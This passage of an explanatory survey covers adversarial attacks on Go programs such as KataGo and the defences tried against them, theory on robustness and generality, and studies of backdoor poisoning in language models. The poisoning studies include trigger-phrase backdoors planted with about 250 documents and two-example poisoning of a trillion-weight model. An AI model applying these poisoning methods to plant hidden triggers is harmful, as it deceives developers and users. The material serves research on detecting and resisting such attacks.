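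Pelrine also beat Leela Zero while it searched 100,000 positions per move, and others have used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. So people seem to transfer the attack much more reliably than the automated adversary does. We can't say by how much, because Wang and colleagues give no human win rate for Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and the 14 wins out of 15 were against another version of KataGo.

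The difference makes sense because the adversary's play is suited to KataGo, while a person who understands the idea can change the bait or the timing when a program replies unexpectedly. Pelrine is also good enough at Go to hold the rest of the board while he sets the trap. Someone who studies an automated attack may therefore be able to use it against far more programs than its transfer rate suggests.

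Although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many players used it for practice and analysis, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their adversarial programs did. All the programs in these tests play only Go and learned in similar ways, so the results don't show whether an attack on a narrow system would also work on a general one.

### Three attempts at a defence

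Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The table gives the adversaries' win rates and the computation used to train each one, as a share of the computation used to train its target.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched by target | Attack's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
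| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
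| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

David Wu, KataGo's creator, introduced the first defence in December 2022. He started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained rings. Within months the original attack had almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

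Tseng and colleagues also beat the December 2023 version of KataGo, using a new cyclic attack and a "gift" attack that doesn't use rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. After Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary further and beat the May 2024 version 75% of the time. This extra training used less than 1% as much computation as KataGo's training, although training the older adversary had already used about 8%.

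For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Afterwards, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but a newly trained adversary still won 59% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another adversary, trained separately, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection when KataGo had enough search. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended version won 66% of games against it when both searched 4,096 positions per move.

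The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs are known or thought to use convolutional networks, which process small areas of the board and combine the results. Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, using only games against itself. The original adversary still won 2.5% of its games against this program when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% when the program searched 65,536.

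This is good evidence that convolution isn't the only cause, but weaker evidence about what a defender can achieve. The new program had much less training than KataGo and played at about the level of the best humans. Training the attack took more than four times as much computation as training the program, although most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

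Across all three defences, resisting a known attack took fairly little computation, and finding the next one took more. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A defender who could find varied attacks with less computation might therefore do much better. For now, Tseng and colleagues report that even an amateur could almost always avoid the losing mistakes in all of these attacks.

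### Why the weakness may persist

Since convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely explanation. Such rings are rare in normal games, and a program that plays only against itself has little reason to create them. Setting the trap means giving up much of the board, and it works only if the player can foresee the opponent's mistake. The program can therefore keep this weakness while it improves at everything else.

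If this is right, a program might become more robust by training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do. Tseng and colleagues recommend this but did not test it in Go. The transformer result also does not rule out a problem with deep learning more broadly.

An April 2025 entry in KataGo's *Extra Networks* still describes neural networks for Go as relatively weak in positions with very large groups or races to capture. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and in *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights". But AI Sensei gives no results against the cyclic attack, and the 2024 attacks appear to be the latest published, so it isn't clear whether the newest networks would resist an adversary trained against them.

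## Are there reasons of principle to expect robustness to come with generality?

KataGo has superhuman skill but no breadth, so its failures leave open the hope that breadth will bring robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the FAR.AI essay from March 2023, describes the reasoning behind this hope. Once a system performs as well as a person, it may have learned to represent the world at least as well as a person does, and so be no easier to fool. The argument has three premises:

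1. Attacks exploit features that people do not use.
2. More general models learn features that are more like the ones people use.
3. People, who rely on those features, are hard to attack.

If all three are true, attacks should become less effective as models become more general. FAR.AI's researchers grant that capability often improves robustness, and that image classifiers, for example, become harder to attack if they are first pre-trained on other data. They also grant that many weaknesses come from incompetence, such as KataGo's trouble with positions that require careful counting. But they think worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance.

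### Whether attacks depend on features that people ignore

The first premise fits small pixel changes best. For example, people can't see the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. But attacks built on hardened classifiers can disrupt features that people use, such as an ostrich's head and legs.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* also gives some reason to doubt the premise. Its experiments suggest that people can often work out what a machine will mistake an altered handwritten digit for, though this doesn't mean they would make the same mistake themselves.

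The premise fits attacks outside vision less well. KataGo seems to have lost its rings of stones because it lacked a concept that people have. Many jailbreaks use ordinary, persuasive language, which also works on people, so a model that understood language exactly as people do might still be vulnerable to them.

### When accuracy rewards fragile features

The second premise assumes that as a model gets better at a task, it moves towards the features people use. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which greater accuracy leads away from robust features. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

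- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each a random number with average ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is very small.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but many together are very informative. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and η is 0.03. Their average is close to 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.8% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time if p is 0.95.

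An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature's average to that of the other class, even though the change is small compared with the feature's natural spread. Averaging the weak features then gives the wrong label more than 99.8% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the same change hardly affects it.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every very accurate classifier has this weakness. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

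δ · p / (1 − p).

When p is 0.95, this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can get at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs in which the two kinds of feature disagree. In unaltered data they disagree about 5% of the time, when the strong feature is wrong, and a very accurate classifier must follow the weak features in these cases. Under attack they disagree about 95% of the time, which is 19 times as often, and the weak features are wrong in those cases.

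More training data can't solve this problem, because even the most accurate classifier possible for unaltered inputs is fragile. Another classifier scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues showed that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier doesn't find it, but adversarial training does.

The conflict arises only if the fragile features contain information that the robust ones lack. If p were 0.999, a classifier could rely on the strong feature alone and score 99.9% with or without an attack. A more general model might be in this position if it could draw on context that narrower models don't have. But ordinary training favors using fragile features as long as they improve the model's accuracy at all. Tsipras and colleagues note that models outscore people on some benchmarks, and suggest that this may be because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

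There is some evidence of the same conflict in real networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. All 18 were narrow and are now old, and they differed in design as well as accuracy, so the comparison can't show how greater breadth would affect robustness.

FAR.AI's researchers infer from such results that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable, because making them robust would make them somewhat less capable. They suggest that developers could build a system that is more capable than they need and give up some of that capability for robustness.

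### Which pictures a network accepts as a cat

If general models see as people do, they should label as cats roughly the same images that people do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, their term for the set of all possible images for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9.

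To sample this set, they started from random coloured noise and adjusted it by following the network's gradient until the probability passed 0.9. This is like a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. For an ordinary network, the results still looked like noise to people.

They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread across. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the maximum is 3,072. Their main measure, called the participation ratio, is

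(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3² / 3, or 3. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, the ratio is close to 1.

The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

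The more dimensions a set has, the closer it tends to be to a random point, just as a random point in a room is usually nearer to a sheet stretched across the room than to a thread. Salvatore and colleagues calculated that, for a simplified, egg-shaped set among CIFAR-sized pictures, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set fell from about 500 when the set had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. Two random pictures are 512 apart by the same measure. If a network's "cat" set spans most of the dimensions of the space of possible pictures, almost any photograph of a dog is a small change away from a picture the network classifies as a cat.

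If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, which they plot without giving a coefficient. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of real photographs. People could recognise samples only from the lowest-dimensional classes of highly robust networks, such as a "deer" set with a ratio of 80.

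The results for CLIP are the most relevant to generality. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", CLIP's sets had a ratio above 135,000, where the maximum is 150,528. An ordinary ImageNet classifier had a ratio above 130,000, so CLIP's broader training had not made its sets noticeably smaller. CLIP's result for a string of random letters was about the same as for a real description.

However, the comparison uses different standards for people and for CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues used photographs to represent what people recognise, but people also recognise cats in grainy pictures and sketches, so they would accept a much larger set of pictures. For CLIP, the test counted only pictures whose similarity to the description was at least 0.6. Real photographs of cats reach about 0.3 for a simple description, so the set measured for CLIP leaves out typical photographs.

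The correlation with robust accuracy may also come partly from the sampling method. Random noise has a participation ratio close to the maximum. If small changes to noise are enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays high. A robust network requires larger changes, which lower the ratio by making the samples less like noise. A high ratio may therefore be partly another sign that a network is easy to fool, and the correlation doesn't show that high dimension is the cause.

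### How much data robustness needs

A model might be capable of robustness but lack the data to learn it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a task with two classes. Each class is a wide cloud of points in d dimensions, and the two clouds have opposite centres.

In this task, one labelled example is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy. If an attacker may change each of the d coordinates by up to ε, where ε is a small constant, the learner needs roughly ε²√d examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. No learning method can avoid this requirement.

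The reason resembles the earlier toy calculation with pixels. A single example gives a rough estimate of the class's centre, with some error in every coordinate. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary points, but an attacker can change each coordinate in the direction that makes the errors add up. Averaging over more examples shrinks the errors the attacker can exploit. The square root of d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 388 for an ImageNet picture of the usual size, so the extra data needed could be considerable.

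Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all its training pictures correctly even under attack. On new pictures, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Its ability to recognise pictures carried over to new ones much better than its robustness did.

This result is more encouraging than the one from Tsipras and colleagues. In the task with two clouds, a classifier that averages its examples becomes robust once it has enough of them, even without adversarial training, whereas in the task with strong and weak features, no amount of data makes the most accurate classifier robust. Real photographs could resemble either task or neither, but CLIP remains fragile despite its huge training set, which suggests that data alone isn't enough.

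Whether robustness requires extra data also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like a picture with only black and white pixels. A classifier that first rounds each altered value back to +1 or −1 needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Images of handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, which may be why robustness came much sooner for them than for photographs.

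### How large a robust model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give the best theoretical reason to think that a model's size affects its robustness. They measure robustness by a function's Lipschitz constant, L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If L is large, a small change to the input can cause a large change in the output.

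Suppose a model with p weights fits n training points in d dimensions, and fits them so closely that it has partly memorised the noise in their labels. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, Bubeck and Sellke proved that

L ≥ √(nd / p).

A model can generally fit n points with only n weights, but it needs about n·d weights to keep L near 1. For a million points in a thousand dimensions, that is a billion weights. The table shows what this means for models of different sizes. The last column gives the weaker bound that still holds without one of the theorem's main assumptions.

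| Weights (p) | Lowest possible L, √(nd / p) | Without the isoperimetry assumption, √(n / p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.03 |

The proof compares how unlikely it is that a smooth function fits the data with how many functions a model can represent. The argument is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1:

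1. Choose one function before seeing the data. In many high-dimensional spaces, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't easily give +1 at some points and −1 at others. The chance that it fits all n points is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. Count the functions available. A model with p weights can represent about eᵖ functions that differ meaningfully.
3. Combine the two. Some function in the model is likely to fit the data only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

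The assumption in the first step is called isoperimetry. It holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and for some curved surfaces inside a larger space. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that it is most useful for functions of moderate steepness in high-dimensional spaces. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved the weaker bound, which does not depend on the number of dimensions. The need for d times as many weights therefore depends on how the data are distributed.

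Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion weights, though they call this estimate highly speculative. They used an effective dimension much smaller than the number of pixels, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than that number would allow. The networks researchers had adversarially trained by then had between 100 million and a billion weights. The only reason there were no robust models may have been that nobody had trained one large enough.

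However, the theorem shows only that a smooth fit requires a large model, not that a large model will fit the data smoothly. A billion weights make an L of 1 possible in the example above, but the same weights can also represent far steeper functions that fit the data equally well, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce the smooth one. This fits the earlier results for WideResNet-28-10, which became robust only with adversarial training.

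Smoothness on the training data also isn't the same as correct answers on new pictures under attack. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between the two as an open problem. Their theorem measures the total size of a change across all pixels, while most experiments limit the change to each pixel.

Greater generality could even make the requirement harder to meet. A broader model usually learns from more examples, and the number of weights it needs rises in proportion to the number of examples, n. But the theorem applies only to models that fit their training data so closely that they fit some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer might avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the model begins to memorise noise.

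### Attacks that work on every model

Whether an attack must transfer can also depend on how much computation each side has. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things: a backdoor that the model's owner can use as a hidden watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or what they call a transferable attack.

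In their definition of a transferable attack, the attacker produces inputs that no defender with limited computation can tell apart from ordinary ones, and on which every such defender makes unusually many errors. The definition is unusual because the attacker doesn't alter a particular picture within a budget or start from a surrogate model.

Such attacks seem impossible at first, since inputs that are unusually hard should also look unusual. Głuch and colleagues constructed an example using encryption. The task is to say on which side of a hidden line a point lies, and half of the points come in encrypted form. The defender can compute with encrypted points but can't see where they are. The attack has three steps:

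1. The attacker learns roughly where the line is from the unencrypted points.
2. The attacker chooses a point very close to the line, where any model's mistakes are concentrated.
3. The attacker encrypts the point, so the defender can't see that it is a difficult case.

The attack works even if the defender has much more computation than the attacker, up to a limit. If the attacker's model has an error rate of 1%, a defender near this limit might be wrong on about 0.1% of ordinary inputs but about 5% of the attacker's inputs. This is a large increase, but far from the near-total failure that PGD causes in an ordinary classifier.

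The example shows that some tasks allow attacks that no model of limited size can avoid, however well its developer trains it. We can infer little from it about recognising photographs. Głuch and colleagues proved that any task with such an attack must be hard enough to provide a basic ingredient of cryptography. They also proved that defences exist for tasks whose possible rules are simple enough, even against an attacker with unlimited computation, although they let the defender reject suspicious inputs instead of answering.

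### Whether people are proof that robust recognition is possible

To test the third premise fairly, researchers need images designed to fool people. The premise seems obvious because people see a panda in the image that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon, but that image was designed to fool GoogLeNet.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues came closer to this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They took ten image classifiers, gave each a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the human eye does, and built attacks on all ten at once. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, so people could notice the changes but still recognise the object if they had time.

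Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial, a picture appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing. The participant then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Elsayed and colleagues compared pictures altered towards the wrong answer with unaltered ones. They also tested pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation lowers image quality about as much but no longer lines up with the object.

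| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the direction of the perturbation didn't matter, about half the people should have done worse with the attack than with the flipped version. About two thirds did, counting each group of pictures separately, though these counts don't measure how much worse they did. The difference in average accuracy was very unlikely to be due to chance for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

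In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to look like a dog. They chose the attacker's answer more than half the time in all three groups, so the attack influenced which mistake they made. The effect was clear when people answered quickly but not when they took longer.

The effect on networks was much larger. Elsayed and colleagues tested the attacks on two classifiers they had not used to build them. The attacks fooled these classifiers between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbation changed their answers less than 1.5% of the time.

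Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later reported that subtle changes to images can influence people too, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). All seven researchers from the 2018 study also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent replication.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the objects in the 2018 pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may become more robust when they have time to use the brain's feedback connections, which the classifiers lacked. If so, researchers might be able to build the same protection into a model. Alternatively, people may remain vulnerable, but attacks built on these classifiers may not transfer to a brain that has had time to use those connections.

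Only a white-box attack could properly separate these explanations, and nobody can run one on a person. No one can measure the strength of every connection in a living brain and so calculate the gradient that PGD needs. Estimating the gradient by trial and error wouldn't work either. An ImageNet-sized picture has 150,528 pixel values, so testing each one for a second would take about 42 hours for a single step of the attack. Changing one value would almost never alter the person's answer, and the person would tire and learn during the test.

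The attacks on people in these studies are therefore all transferred attacks, which give only a lower bound on human vulnerability. People are clearly much harder than networks to fool with attacks built on networks, but we don't know how well they would resist attacks built on their own brains.

The definition of a mistake also favours people. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the original picture, and they relied on people with unlimited time to confirm that the object hadn't changed. If a small alteration persuaded everyone that a cat was a dog, researchers might conclude that the picture now showed a dog. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that testing people without a time limit would require a better standard than human judgement.

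### FAR.AI's forecast

People are easier to exploit outside the laboratory. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites cult members who have lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. FAR.AI's researchers conclude that human-level intelligence isn't enough to make a system robust.

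In March 2023, they estimated when adversarial robustness would be solved. They related this estimate to the arrival of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

These are personal judgements, and the standard for "solved" is low. It requires only that attackers can't in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade.

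FAR.AI's researchers thought an early solution was possible through a new insight or steady progress, but a decade of research with modest results made them doubtful. They thought a later solution was more likely because much more money would be at stake by then and AI could do some of the research. They compared this with cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades. The DES cipher, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, AES, has withstood intense study since 2001.

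Attackers would also have better AI, which is the main reason the problem might never be solved. The researchers would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but find it very plausible that newer attacks would. They think perfect robustness is possible in sufficiently narrow situations. For example, a program can play noughts and crosses without ever losing because it can check every possible game. They expect even a limited guarantee to be harder to achieve in the open-ended settings that general systems have to deal with.

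## Do larger models dilute poisoned training data?

Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where almost anyone can publish a page. An attacker can therefore poison a model by writing pages and waiting for a developer to collect them. According to the dilution argument, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text.

The dilution argument works only if the attacker needs a fixed share of the training text. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of it. That is about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, and about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger training set may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more text draws on more places where someone can plant a few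 hundred pages.

### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument by pretraining 72 language models from scratch. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated each combination three times.

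The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document starts with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then noticeably worse.

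With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and the table below shows what share of each model's training data that is. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed to match the share that was enough for the smallest model.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
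|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The result might have come from two effects cancelling out. Larger models see more clean text, but they may also learn more from each example. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of text. At each size, the attack worked about equally well despite the fourfold difference in clean text. Over this range, neither model size nor the amount of clean text made much difference.

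"Near-constant" is a fair description, but testing only three counts of poisoned documents (100, 250 and 500) is a coarse test. If the number needed had risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, 100 would still have failed at every size and 250 would still have worked. The best evidence against such a rise comes from the 500-document runs, where Souly and colleagues could follow the backdoor during training and saw it take hold after about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size.

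They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they continued training a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, using data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. At any point in training, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

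### What the experiment leaves open

An attacker would probably prefer a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests to one that makes it write gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after further training. They did not put the poisoned models through safety training, so they did not test whether a more harmful backdoor planted with 250 web pages would survive it.

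Further training on clean text may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the language-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

They did test a harmful backdoor in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. However, they varied only the number of harmless requests in the clean data. The clean data also included harmful requests with refusals, which most directly contradict the poison, but their number always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Adding thousands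 of extra refusals might have diluted the poison more successfully.

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and companies now release far larger ones. A developer who filters out nonsense before training might catch documents that end in hundreds of random tokens. But Souly and colleagues did not try to find the most effective documents, so an attacker who chose them carefully might need fewer than 250.

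### When the number matters and when the share does

Part of the explanation may be that developers usually train on small batches of examples and adjust the weights after each batch. In a batch of 32 with one poisoned example, that example contributes 1/32 of the adjustment, whether the whole training set has a thousand examples or a billion. Adding clean data creates more batches without poison but doesn't reduce the poison's share of the batches that contain it.

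More clean data does dilute the poison if a developer computes every adjustment to the model from the whole training set at once. Ten poisoned examples then contribute 1% of each adjustment in a set of 1,000 examples, but only 0.5% in a set of 2,000.

A test in *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on a few poisoned examples, then doubled the clean data and kept the poison the same. The attack's success rate fell to 0% when they trained on all the data at once, but with small batches it reached as much as 71%, varying a good deal between runs. Real training uses small batches, so a test that trains on everything at once could make a dataset look safer than it is.

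Batches without poison can still undo the attack if they teach the opposite behaviour. This is unlikely for a rare trigger phrase, because clean text seldom contains the phrase and so teaches the model little about what should follow it. It is more likely for poison meant to change how a model behaves all the time.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison of the second kind. They had a "teacher" model give short answers to everyday requests while favouring some target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable approval of it, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. To measure success, they asked the student for its favourite in the relevant category, such as religion or country, in 50 wordings and counted how often it named the target.

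Here the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean; both sets were 40% poisoned. The preference also transferred much better through answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, than through answers with little room for variation.

This conflicts with Souly and colleagues' finding only if all poison works in the same way. A liking for Catholicism can affect the answer to almost any open-ended request, so clean answers from a teacher without that preference train the student against it. The attack's success would then depend on the balance between poisoned and clean answers. Draganov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their comparison covers only one student model and one target. Their shares of poison were also thousands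 of times larger than those in the pretraining experiments.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Even if clean data often fails to dilute poison, a model's size could still matter by changing how much the model learns from each poisoned example. Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Draganov and colleagues tested their attack with 30 targets on Gemma 3 models of different sizes and also found it more effective in the larger ones.

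In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and attack success. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison has no trigger phrase but affects only one kind of task. For instance, a model might mention a certain country whenever someone asks it for a poem. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's chosen word or a word from the chosen category.

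The attack's success rate, averaged over 16 versions, ranged from 25.9% for Mistral 7B to 52.2% for Qwen 2 14B. Across all 12 models, size and success rate have a rank correlation of about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. The models come from five families, and companies train their models differently, so comparing sizes within a family removes some of those differences.

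| Family | Average success rate, smallest model first |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Qwen 2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
| Qwen 3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |

The largest model in three of the four families was easier to poison than the smallest, so Sun and colleagues' results slightly support those of Bowen and colleagues. The pattern is weak, though, and the design of the attack mattered more than model size. Putting the chosen word into each poisoned example five times instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Asking for answers of 1,000 words instead of 100 cut the success rate from 34% to 12%. A difference in design between two studies could therefore easily hide an effect of model size or be mistaken for one.

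The task and the stage of training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A model needs no knowledge to produce gibberish, so a larger one has no obvious advantage in learning to do it. But a student model has to detect very faint associations to acquire a liking for Catholicism from answers that never mention it, and a larger model may have learned more of these associations. Souly and colleagues poisoned models that were still learning language, whereas the fine-tuning studies used finished models, and a larger finished model already has more knowledge when it is trained on the poisoned examples.

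The largest model in any of these experiments is Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion at a time. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned it on 200 clean examples and two poisoned examples that taught it to refuse harmless requests after a trigger. When the two poisoned examples were carefully chosen, the attack succeeded 72% of the time. On the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B, two chosen examples among 200 clean ones succeeded 0% of the time, and the attack needed four to pass 70%.

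Muhamed and colleagues note that the result for Kimi is consistent with larger models needing less poison. It is poor evidence for an effect of size, however, because they trained Kimi on small batches and LLaMA on all the data at once. Switching to small batches had also restored their attack when they doubled the clean data. The experiment does show that two well-chosen examples in a small training set can poison a model with a trillion weights.

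### General damage from poisoned text

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, with no trigger or target. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by pretraining models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion weights. They added documents of gibberish or unexpected French to the training text, then tested the models on clean text alone. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same design on the same schedule, and defined the damage as

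Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If the clean model's perplexity is 20 and the poisoned model's is 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. They found that the damage roughly follows a power law,

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens (not the perturbation budget of earlier sections), and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements.

The exponent a determines how well dilution works. If a is 1, training on 20 times as much clean text with the same amount of poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 20. If a is 0.5, the factor is only about 4.5. Adding clean text helps as long as a is above zero, so the dilution argument holds for this kind of harm.

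Both C and a were higher for larger models, so a larger model can be damaged more than a smaller one at one poison rate and less at another. As an invented example, a small model might have C = 1 and a = 0.8, and a large one C = 2 and a = 1.

| Poisoned share (ε) | Damage to small model | Damage to large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

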